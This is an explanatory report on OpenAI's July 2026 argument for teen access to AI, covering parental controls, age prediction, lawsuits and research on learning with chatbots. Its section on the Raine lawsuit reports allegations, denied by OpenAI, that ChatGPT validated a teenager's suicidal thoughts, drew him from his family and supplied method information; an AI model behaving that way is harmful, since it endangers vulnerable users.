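# OpenAI's July 2026 case for giving teenagers access to AI with safeguards

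## What did OpenAI publish in July 2026, and what led to it?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a short policy statement titled *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* on its website on 16 July 2026. It argues that teenagers under 18 should be able to use AI if the products have protections designed for their age. The statement followed a year of lawsuits over the deaths of ChatGPT users, some of them teenagers, and a series of new safety features.

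ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that people write or talk to in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which is software trained on an enormous quantity of text to continue a conversation. It composes each reply on the spot, so the same program will explain a chemistry formula and respond to a remark about loneliness. OpenAI's terms exclude children under 13, and its teen protections cover users aged 13 to 17.

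### The argument and the four commitments

OpenAI wrote that keeping teens away from AI until adulthood would leave them "less prepared to use one of the defining technologies of their time." It compared this to telling an earlier generation to stay off the internet and search engines until 18. It also wrote that access "must be paired with protections designed specifically for teens."

OpenAI's support for these claims is fairly thin. It said that in a single week, nearly nine in ten teens on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. It described Oriana McKenzie, a student who said ChatGPT had helped her become first in her high school class. It also referred to an early evaluation with "promising gains in student performance" from tools like Study Mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides a student with questions and steps instead of giving the answer. It cited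 no research on how people fare as adults after growing up with or without AI, so that part of the argument rests only on the comparison with the internet.

In this work, OpenAI commits to putting teens' safety ahead of its other goals when they conflict, directing teens to offline support "in times of need", treating them "as teens", and being open about what they can expect.

OpenAI had made nearly the same promises seven months earlier, in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The Model Spec is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, and the December 2025 update added a section on teens, the Under-18 Principles. The older wording is fuller in places. In December, treating teens like teens meant "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults", and real-world support included encouraging offline relationships in general, while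 the July version mentions only "times of need". The difference may just be editing, since OpenAI also wrote in July that ChatGPT should not become a substitute for real-world relationships. The Principles describe what OpenAI calls "our intended model behavior", and only testing can show whether ChatGPT behaves that way with an actual 14-year-old.

### What was new

OpenAI accompanied the argument with three product changes. Parents could now set a teen's new chats to start in Study Mode, which previously had been the teen's choice. Teens who spend a long time in ChatGPT would get more frequent reminders to take a break. OpenAI would also tell parents when it had deactivated a teen's account for violent threats or acts of violence.

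The Study Mode switch and the notice to parents work only if a teen's account is linked to a parent's, which both must agree to. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), either one can send an invitation, and once the other accepts, the parent can manage the teen's settings. The teen can undo the link, but the parent gets a message if that happens.

OpenAI had already announced the Study Mode switch and the violence notice three days before its 16 July post, in an update now at the top of *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), the copy of its parental-controls announcement on its German site. The company described the notices there as narrow and not intended for fiction, gaming, political discussion, general anger or abstract questions. Hemmadi (2026), reporting for the Canadian business outlet The Logic on the day of the post, described OpenAI as "slightly expanding"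 its parental controls and noted that parents still could not read the chats.

OpenAI had consulted Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence, about the notices. In an endorsement for the post, Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, called telling a parent about a serious concern "a critical first step", but also "one of many measures that will be needed". Most of what was new on 16 July was therefore the argument for access.

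### The Semafor interview

Two remarks often quoted alongside the July post come from an article Semafor published a day later, *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026), and do not appear in the post itself. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth well-being, told the news outlet that "AI is not social media," arguing that teens use the company's tools mainly for schoolwork. Jonas also said of OpenAI's approach, "The principle here is to avoid the mistakes that were made before us."

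According to *Lauren Jonas*, a profile from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), which OpenAI joined in 2026, Jonas has spent nearly a decade on youth well-being and led such work at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, before moving to OpenAI. Jonas therefore knows first-hand what a social media company tried and where it fell short, but as an OpenAI employee still has an interest in claiming that AI is different from social media.

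In the same article, Semafor loosely paraphrased OpenAI as saying that kids "will be less prepared for life as adults" without early practice. OpenAI's own sentence concerns only readiness to use AI. It is close to common sense that people who have never used a tool are worse at using it at first, but showing that they are less prepared for adult life would require evidence about work, study or well-being years later. OpenAI did not make that broader claim in the July post, and it is fair to hold the company only to what it wrote.

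Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, accepts only adults and asks users for their birth date. Meta had just said it would notify parents if their child discussed self-harm with its chatbot, a move Semafor described as following OpenAI's lead. The article also includes the objection that the whole approach requires teens to give their real ages and connect a parent's account, which they have little incentive to do.

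### The Raine lawsuit

The events that led to the post began on 11 April 2025, when Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August that year.

In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Adam's parents say he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish grammar. They say that by late autumn he was telling it about anxiety and loneliness, and later about thoughts of suicide. The Raines allege that the chatbot validated those thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him information about methods. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, including its stored memory of intimate details, its imitation of human empathy, its tendency to agree with the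 user and its availability at any hour. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to do so for self-harm.

The Raines brought seven claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require a plaintiff to prove carelessness. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and a survival action, which lets a family pursue claims the dead person could have brought. The Raines want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

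OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In its court answer of 25 November 2025, the company called the death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts he had had for several years before using it. In a statement published the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said the complaint quoted selectively from his chats. It had given the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders could not check either side's account against them. The family later chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

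The Raines say that ChatGPT sometimes added a perfunctory crisis referral and then carried on with the conversation. A crisis referral is a reply that points a user in danger to a hotline, a health professional or a medical service. Their account is compatible with ChatGPT having made a hundred referrals, so much of the dispute is about whether a referral is enough when the conversation continues afterwards.

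The case is also relevant to what Jonas told Semafor. If his parents are right, Adam was for some weeks the kind of user OpenAI describes, a student getting help with homework, and then used the same ChatGPT account for a very different purpose. Figures on what most teens do with ChatGPT in a given week cannot rule out such a change in a few of them.

More suits followed, and Judge Stephen M. Murphy grouped twelve cases for joint handling in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February 2026. They include the Raine case and a suit over the death of another teenager, Amaurie Lacey. Not all of them are about teenagers; Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, for example, are suing over harm to themselves. OpenAI supported the grouping and Matthew Raine opposed it. The court was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026,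 according to the legal news service MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The allegations were still unproven when OpenAI published the July post.

### From parental controls to the July post

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, about five weeks after the Raines sued. Parents with linked accounts could set Quiet Hours, a daily period when the teen could not use ChatGPT, and could receive a notification if OpenAI's staff saw signs of acute distress. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuit in the announcement, and said it had worked with experts, advocacy groups and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The timing suggests that the lawsuit may have played a part, but it does not show how much of the work was already under way.

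In November 2025, OpenAI published its Teen Safety Blueprint, a policy document on how AI products for teens should work. The blueprint also touches on the lessons of social media. OpenAI published the Under-18 Principles on 18 December.

Until then, the protections applied only if a teen gave an age under 18 at sign-up or linked their account to a parent's. With age prediction, a model that estimates from account and usage signals whether a user is under 18, ChatGPT could also apply teen settings to users who had claimed to be older or had not given an age. OpenAI said on 18 December that the rollout was in its early stages, and it gave more detail on 20 January 2026 in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

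The violence notice arose from a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. Police said an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over possible violent activity but had not told the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said human reviewers had examined the account and "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

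Moon (2026) connected the new notice with that shooting in *OpenAI Will Start Notifying Parents If Their Teen Has Been Kicked Off*, a report for the technology site Engadget. OpenAI did not do so in the July post. The connection is also imperfect, because such a notice in June 2025 could have reached a parent only if the account holder was still under 18 and had agreed to link the account.

Pressure from state governments was also growing. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over concerns that included harm to children.

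### August to October 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens. It is a set of settings, classifiers (programs that sort content by risk) and interface features that ChatGPT applies to any account it treats as a teen's, not a separate app or model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) repeats the four commitments and puts schoolwork first. The Associated Press covered the launch in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026). That headline goes further than OpenAI, which described the safeguards as "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content.

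An early response came from the Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on media and technology. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute noted that teens could make the chatbot's tone friendlier and warmer, and that this might conflict with OpenAI's rule against encouraging emotional dependence. On 7 October it published a full test of the product (the October assessment). OpenAI consulted Common Sense Media on parental controls, and Jonas's job includes their partnership.

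A week later, on 14 October, eight more states sued. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming that its products were safe, and emphasize what it told parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Many of the claims are similar to those that states had brought against Meta, which settled in August.

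## Would teenagers kept from AI until 18 be less prepared as adults?

OpenAI's claim about preparedness takes up one sentence of the July post. To get from there to the conclusion that teens should have ChatGPT at home, a reader has to accept five premises:

1. AI will shape adult life.
2. Using AI well is a skill.
3. People need to practise that skill before they turn 18.
4. A general chatbot, used at home, gives them that practice.
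5. The gain outweighs the harm.

OpenAI stated the first premise outright, writing that AI "will heavily shape their future". It gave no forecast, but in 2026 the premise hardly needs one. It took the second premise for granted, which is also reasonable. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), which describes an experiment in training people for office work, defines competence with AI as including writing precise, goal-oriented prompts and routinely checking the output for accuracy, bias and relevance, and people can clearly do both badly.

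OpenAI supports its claim that practice has to come before 18 only with a comparison to the internet. Neither its usage figure nor Oriana McKenzie's story is evidence that teenagers get better at judging ChatGPT's answers, so they don't establish that using it at home is the right kind of practice. OpenAI listed its safeguards but did not estimate the benefits or harms of giving teenagers access.

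### The comparison with the internet and search engines

Comparing AI to the internet around 2000 is fair in several ways. Both are useful for almost any school subject and many jobs, and the same product that helps a teen with homework can also expose them to things parents wouldn't want. Families and schools mostly handled the internet's risks with filters, supervision and house rules, and a ban on search engines until 18 would look odd in hindsight.

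But using a chatbot is different from using a search engine. Someone who searches has to pick pages from a list, read them and put an answer together, which gives them some practice in weighing sources. A chatbot does the reading and writing for them and produces a single fluent answer, often without making clear where it came from. A teen can hand in that answer having practised only how to ask for it. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot also keeps up a conversation, so a teen may confide in it.

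ChatGPT's ease of use also works against OpenAI's argument, because the easier a tool is to learn, the less a person loses by learning it late. Early users of the web had to learn what to type and how to tell an advertisement from a result, whereas ChatGPT takes ordinary sentences. The hard part of using AI is judging whether an answer is right, which depends a good deal on knowing the subject.

Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so a teenager without a ChatGPT account would still come across AI most days. Without open access, teenagers would therefore use AI less and in more limited ways, but they would be unlikely to reach 18 knowing nothing about it.

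The comparison with the internet is very useful because a generation has already grown up online, and researchers have tested how well those people use computers.

### Did growing up with computers make people good at using them?

In 2001 the writer Marc Prensky popularised the term "digital native" for young people who grow up with digital technology and supposedly become fluent in it, as children do in their first language. If growing up with computers did make people fluent in them, that would be a good reason to expect something similar with AI.

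The best international data come from the International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS), run by the research association IEA. It tests eighth-grade students, most of them about 14, on computer tasks such as building a web page or deciding whether a site is reliable. The 2023 round included more than 130,000 students in 35 education systems, according to IEA's *ICILS 2023 International Report results and resources now available online* (2024).

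Some of the results support OpenAI's case. *Preparing for Life in a Digital World* (Fraillon et al., 2020) reported that in the 2018 round, students with at least five years' experience of computers averaged 515 points, and those with less averaged 484. The gap is about a third of the scale's standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), which is 100 points. It ranged from 10 points in Germany to 63 in Uruguay.

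The link between computer experience and scores barely shrank when Fraillon et al. adjusted for social background, gender and several other factors, falling from 9.0 to 8.0 points for each one-unit step in experience. The adjustment matters because children who get a computer early may also have richer or better-educated parents. Students who used computers every day scored about 24 points higher than the rest after the same adjustments. The researchers cautioned that a survey taken at one moment is not robust evidence of cause, since a teen who is already good with computers may use them more.

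Students' computer skills have fallen as their computer use at school has risen. *Digital Natives* (Fraillon, 2026) compared seven countries that took part in both 2013 and 2023. The share of students who said they used computers at school every day rose by 39 percentage points on average, though the wording of the question changed slightly between rounds. The share who reached the study's second level, roughly the minimum for simple research and document tasks, fell by 11 points. More computer time did not necessarily cause the fall, since much else changed in that decade, including the pandemic school closures. But if exposure were enough to build the skill, scores should have risen.

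The 2023 results also show that students could operate computers better than they could judge online information. On individual tasks, Fraillon found that 94% of students could open at least one of two links in a document and 87% could download a file from a chat message. Only 24% could describe one way to check whether a website was a reliable source, and 4% could describe two. Yet 84% believed they could judge the trustworthiness of online information at least moderately well. Operating a chatbot takes almost no skill, so a teen would mostly need to practise judgment.

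An experiment can give better evidence than surveys on whether early access causes later skill, though it may not settle the question. From 2009 Peru's government gave laptops to children in some rural primary schools under the One Laptop per Child programme. In *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues compared 296 schools selected for the programme by lottery with 235 that were not selected. In 2013 they tested fifth- and sixth-graders in 140 of the schools. Children in the laptop schools scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on using the programme's laptop, which would put an average child ahead of about 65% of the comparison group. The benefit was only marginally significant for skill on ordinary PCs, and the researchers found no effect on internet skills.

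In the journal version, *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025), the team followed the children through school records for up to ten years and found no significant effect on secondary-school results or university enrolment. This is about the closest the research comes to OpenAI's question of how early access affects people later.

The laptop study is still an imperfect comparison with teenagers using ChatGPT. The children were younger than ChatGPT's users, their laptops had no internet connection (which largely explains the result for internet skills), and their teachers rarely used the laptops in class. The laptops also ran their own unusual software, whereas skill with one chatbot probably carries over well to another. That last difference helps OpenAI's case less than it may seem, because if chatbots are so similar and easy to use, someone who starts at 18 has less to catch up on.

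### How quickly do adults learn to use AI?

Nobody could yet have compared adults who started using AI at 13 with adults who started at 18, because children who were 13 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 are still under 18. But there is some research on how adults get better at using AI.

In an Economic Index report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude from one week in February 2026. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, and had Claude assess whether each conversation succeeded. The experienced users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 once the company also adjusted for model, country and type of use.

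This supports the idea that people get better at using AI with practice. But the gap is modest, and Anthropic acknowledged that it may overstate the effect of practice, because early adopters are often technical people and those who got little out of Claude had left before the company took its sample. Claude's users are also supposed to be adults, so any learning in the data happened after 18.

A randomised trial gives a better idea of how much teaching can do in a short time. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied first-year students, all adults, on an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga. They randomly assigned everyone on the course to one of four versions of a lesson meant to get students to ask a chatbot for help with learning instead of a finished answer. The least demanding version was a two-sentence reminder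 to treat AI as a tutor. In the most demanding, students built a prompt piece by piece in their own words while an automated system gave feedback.

Before and after the lesson, students wrote prompts for an imaginary classmate who was stuck on some code. Graders looked for six elements, such as the learner's level, the exact difficulty and a limit on what the chatbot should give away. Scores rose by 8 percentage points with the reminder and by 51 with the fullest version. The gains were still there six weeks later, when students wrote a prompt with pen and paper during the final exam.

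This evidence is limited because only 431 of the 1,024 students completed every stage, the graders rewarded the formula the lesson had taught, and the four groups did equally well in the exam itself. Still, a single lab assignment made a large difference to adults, which is some evidence against the view that the skill takes years of early practice. The trial also gives some reason to doubt that ordinary use is enough. A group that gains 51 points on a 100-point scale must have started below 50, although in a survey cited by Xiao and colleagues, 94% of undergraduates already used AI for academic work.

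Guidance also seems to matter for what people learn with AI. In one trial in the review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 95 undergraduates who had never taken a construction-related course reviewed construction-engineering material. Those who had a chatbot and a set method for prompting it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a later test without AI than those who had only lecture slides. Those who had the chatbot but no set method scored 0.09 higher, which is almost no difference.

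All of this research has a measurement problem. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests of skill with AI, found that 13 of the scales relied on people's ratings of their own ability and only three had them answer questions or carry out tasks. Most students in the ICILS results overrated themselves, so a teen's confidence with ChatGPT should count for very little as evidence of preparedness.

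### A 13-year-old in 2026

A 13-year-old who starts using ChatGPT in 2026 will have five years of experience with it when she turns 18 in 2031, and will very likely be better at using it than someone the same age who waited until 18 to start.

How long a teenager's head start with AI lasts depends partly on how much of what she learned in 2026 is still useful in 2031. The field changes a lot in five years. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, and Anthropic released its first Claude model only in March 2023. Almost everybody who uses AI at work today is 22 or older, so they were already adults when ChatGPT came out and had to learn as adults, although nobody can say how much better they would be with an earlier start.

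Tricks for wording prompts will probably become outdated quickly, as will knowledge of what a particular model gets wrong. The habits of saying exactly what you want, checking facts and noticing when an answer doesn't make sense should last much longer. Unfortunately, a teenager who starts early and gets used to accepting whatever comes back is likely to keep that habit too. Teenagers who don't use AI until 18 can still learn to write clearly and check facts in ordinary history or science lessons.

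Someone who starts using AI at 18 will, within six months, have used it for as long as some of the people Anthropic counted as experienced. But she may still be behind people who started earlier. In the same data, the education level reflected in users' prompts rose by almost a year of schooling for each additional year since they signed up. This may be because people keep improving for years, or because the first people to sign up were already better educated.

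Late starters would stay behind only if most of the early starters' skill stayed useful as the tools changed, the skill was slow to learn at 18 or much easier to learn at 13, and late starters had no other way to learn it in the meantime. The research offers little support for any of these conditions, and the Toronto trial is evidence against slow learning at 18, at least for writing good prompts.

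A short-lived gap could also do lasting damage, and this seems the most plausible version of OpenAI's argument. If the late starter spends her first year at university or in a job learning what her classmates or colleagues already know, she could get worse grades or lose an opportunity to one of them. But this depends on others having started earlier. The disadvantage could be real if her parents were the only ones to say no, whereas she would be behind only people from elsewhere if every teen in the country waited. OpenAI wrote about "keeping teens from using it until adulthood" without distinguishing a family's decision from a company's or a government's.

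### Supervised use and teaching about AI

Teens could also learn about AI at school and use it there with a teacher, without open access at home. OpenAI proposed much of this in its Teen AI Literacy Blueprint, *A Strong and Safe Start with AI* (November 2025). The blueprint calls for "broad access to AI at home, at school" and as teens enter the workforce, but most of its detail is about teaching.

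Under the blueprint, teachers would decide how and how quickly to introduce AI in their classrooms, and they might begin by using it only to plan lessons. Schools would add short AI modules to existing courses. A history class, for instance, could compare original documents with an AI-written summary. OpenAI also wants more rigorous teaching of history, civics, maths, science and literature, because students need that knowledge to question a chatbot's answers. It proposes an Advanced Placement course on AI for high schools. Libraries and community centres would run AI evenings for families.

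Parts of the blueprint fit awkwardly with the July post. OpenAI wants schools to emphasise "learning how to learn" so that graduates can keep retraining as technology changes. If people will have to retrain all their lives, starting to use AI at 18 is less of a handicap. OpenAI also sensibly calls for long-term studies of AI's effects on learning across several school districts, and so acknowledges that such evidence is still needed.

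On 18 August 2026, the day it launched ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI announced a partnership with CodeAI, which develops AI courses for schools. According to OpenAI's *Partnering with CodeAI to prepare the first AI generation* (2026), the two will set up an advisory council on child development, public policy and learning science, whose guidance is meant to help shape ChatGPT for Teens. They will introduce students to the basics through the Hour of AI and run a national Builders Challenge for high school students, with OpenAI staff as mentors. CodeAI can consult OpenAI's experts about its free year-long high school course, AI Foundations, and OpenAI employees will talk to students about their careers.

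OpenAI justified the partnership by pointing to "a gap between use and understanding" among students. Its main figure is that only 16% of high school leaders say all of their students are learning the technical knowledge to understand AI, which leaves out schools where most but not all students are. It also cited a CodeAI survey in which 75% of high school students said understanding AI would matter more for their futures than it does now. The partnership was to run "over the next year", so it is too early to judge the results, but the reasoning behind it is sound. If students already use AI widely without understanding it, more access alone is unlikely to fix that, which is close to what Fraillon concluded from ICILS.

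Evidence on teaching AI literacy is still limited. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) tested one-off workshops in three government schools, surveying 205 students beforehand and 163 afterwards. More students recognised afterwards that services such as Spotify and TikTok use AI, but the study relied on students' own ratings of their knowledge and confidence. More encouragingly, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. However, a 2025 preprint it cites found that a short course did not reduce students' reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

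Supervised use of AI in class would give teens practice, with someone present to ask how they know an answer is right. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on schools to do it well. In Peru, teachers in schools that received laptops were 35 percentage points more likely than other teachers to report training on them, yet Cueto and colleagues found no improvement in the teachers' digital skills and only a small increase in classroom use. If AI were allowed only in class, a teen whose school taught its use badly, or not at all, would benefit little.

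Home access has its own advantages. OpenAI designed ChatGPT for Teens for use outside the classroom, when help is not always available. It gives the example of Crystal Yang in Texas, who used ChatGPT to help develop Audemy, a platform of audio games for blind students that has reached 200,000 users. A weekly supervised lesson would leave little room for a project like that. However, OpenAI chose Yang as a success story, and most 13-year-olds with a ChatGPT account are not working on anything similar. A school or library could also give motivated teens supervised access for longer projects, which would keep much of the benefit without giving every teen an open-ended chatbot at home.

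## Does ChatGPT help teenagers learn?

A chatbot can help teenagers learn, but it can also cause them to learn less than they would by studying without it. In studies of school students, the result depended largely on whether the chatbot did the work for them or made them do it themselves. OpenAI designed Study Mode to make students do the work, so the case for ChatGPT as a tutor at home depends on how well Study Mode teaches and whether teenagers keep it on.

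### How Study Mode works

Suppose a 14-year-old is stuck on the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 and asks ChatGPT to solve it. ChatGPT would ordinarily multiply out the bracket, gather the terms and give the answer, x = 17, showing every line of working, which the student could simply copy.

With Study Mode on, ChatGPT would probably first ask how she wants to start, or whether she has solved equations with brackets before. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes guiding questions, hints and prompts to reflect, adjusted to the student's level. If she multiplied only the x and wrote 3x − 4, ChatGPT might ask what else the 3 multiplies. Once she had 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, it would ask how to get the x terms onto one side.

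Study Mode also checks understanding with quizzes and open-ended questions. After she got 17, it could ask her to substitute it into both sides of the equation, which should each equal 39. It could then ask her to solve 4(x − 2) = x + 10 without hints, or to explain in her own words why the 3 multiplies both terms.

Study Mode is the ordinary model with extra instructions, which OpenAI wrote with teachers and learning experts. At launch, the company told users to expect "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It also said it had built the feature with college students in mind. Users could switch it off in the middle of a conversation.

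Common Sense Media compared ordinary ChatGPT with Study Mode on an English assignment, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). Its researchers asked about *To Kill a Mockingbird*, then told ChatGPT to cut the answer to one paragraph and add a few typos so it would sound like a ninth-grader wrote it. Ordinary ChatGPT did so, but Study Mode declined.

OpenAI added two related features with ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. With Study Hours, a teen or parent picks the days and times when Study Mode is on by default, such as 4 to 7 pm on school days. Homework reminders point a teen to Study Mode when a request looks like an attempt to shortcut an assignment. As OpenAI describes them, both features encourage teens to use Study Mode but don't force them to. The company gave no figure for how often the system recognises a shortcut. Recognising one can't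 be easy, since a request to solve an equation may come from someone copying homework or from someone checking it.

### The study behind "promising gains"

The "promising gains" that OpenAI cited in its July and August posts on teens come from a study it described in March in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). The participants were college students, but OpenAI did not mention this in either post.

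OpenAI randomly assigned more than 300 students to three groups to prepare for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Two groups had slightly different versions of Study Mode. The control group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI overviews turned off. The study sessions were nominally 40 minutes long, though some students used Study Mode more than others.

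In microeconomics, students who had access to Study Mode scored roughly 15% higher than the control group. This is a relative difference, so if the control group had averaged 60 points, the Study Mode group would have averaged about 69. Students with access also scored higher in neuroscience, but OpenAI could not distinguish the difference from no effect, and it noted that technical problems had reduced some students' study time. The analysis was still under way.

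The "promising gains" were therefore in only one of two subjects, among people older than the teenagers OpenAI was writing about. No one in the study used ordinary ChatGPT, so the study cannot show whether Study Mode's questions teach more than a plain explanation would.

OpenAI acknowledged that an exam score doesn't show whether gains last, and it is developing a set of measures to track students' recall, persistence and motivation over time. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* was sceptical of a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. That scepticism is reasonable, but OpenAI's plan also includes established third-party tests and, where partners supply them, exam scores.

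A trial in Estonia should be much more informative. The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are studying roughly 20,000 upper-secondary students in a 12-month randomised trial, according to OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room*. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reported that the researchers are using standardised tests as well as the students' chat logs. ARY News reported in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* that they expected initial findings in 2026. But the students are 16 to 18, and their schools use an educational version of ChatGPT with prompts written for Estonian teaching, so a good result would be only partial evidence about a 13-year-old using the standard product on their own.

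OpenAI also worked with Bocconi University on an experiment with more than 1,000 students, which OpenAI described in *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026). Access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of their work on an assignment. However, an experiment in Turkey had already shown that doing better work with ChatGPT is different from learning.

### Better practice, worse exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school students in four 90-minute mathematics sessions (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the journal PNAS in 2025). In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on their own, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems.

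Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and hold back the answer. The researchers also supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results as follows, converted here to points out of 100 and adjusted for such things as students' previous grades:

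| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, no help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. Because GPT Tutor had both hints and an answer key, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to preventing the drop in exam scores.

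Bastani and colleagues concluded that the students with GPT Base did worse mainly because they copied from it, rather than because its mistakes misled them. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base that question, it was right only 51% of the time, but its mistakes on a practice problem explained little of the harm on the matching exam problem.

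GPT-4 is now an old model, and the exact numbers would probably differ with a newer one. But copying is still a concern. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, which makes them better at explaining it and also more tempting to copy from.

The students were poor judges of their own learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. This is a good reason to give little weight to personal accounts like Oriana McKenzie's in the July post, even if they are sincere.

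### Tutors designed for a course

More recent trials have found actual gains with AI tutors, mostly with tools that differ from ChatGPT in important ways.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, a tutoring platform for GCSE science, the exam course that English pupils take at about 16. Medly combines several language models with material for the particular exam. Pupils have to write out answers to its questions before it marks them by the exam board's criteria and gives feedback. The pupils in the study were in Years 9 and 10, roughly 13 to 15 years old. Half were to use Medly for 30 minutes a week over four weeks, and the rest revised the same topic with whatever else they liked.

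On the final test, the Medly group averaged about 14 marks out of 35 and the comparison group 11.4. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations, enough to put the average Medly pupil ahead of about 63% of the comparison group. The researchers did not compare practice scores. They called the result provisional, partly because 31% of the 929 pupils who started did not take the final test, and more of those who dropped out were in the comparison group.

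*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a smaller trial that Google's LearnLM Team and the mathematics platform Eedi ran with 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or Google's model LearnLM, with a person checking each of LearnLM's messages before it was sent. LearnLM asked questions to help pupils find their own mistakes.

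After a chat with LearnLM, pupils got the same question right 93% of the time, against 91% after a chat with a human tutor and 65% after a written hint. They answered the first question of the next topic without help, and got it right 66% of the time after LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after a hint. The difference between LearnLM and human tutors could be due to chance, but LearnLM's advantage over written hints was much more certain.

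The human tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with almost no changes. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had run out of patience. A teenager using Study Mode at home has no tutor to adjust the pace, and if the questions become annoying, the obvious response is to switch to ordinary ChatGPT.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer trial, a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had a chatbot instructed to withhold answers until they had made a serious effort. They had to solve each problem before moving on, and the platform blocked copying and pasting. The researchers used GPT-4o to draft practice problems, which teaching assistants checked.

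Half the students got the problems in a fixed order. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of the next problem by estimating what they knew, partly from their conversations with the chatbot. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written final exam taken without AI. Since both groups had the chatbot, the gain came from better-chosen practice problems. The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 participants. The researchers excluded the rest, including students who dropped out or appeared to have cheated.

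Students can also learn from ordinary ChatGPT. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use AI, mainly ChatGPT running GPT-4o. On tests taken without AI, these students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. Most of the AI users asked it to explain things. The 9% who used it only to write for them handed in much better essays, but had no advantage when they wrote without it the following week.

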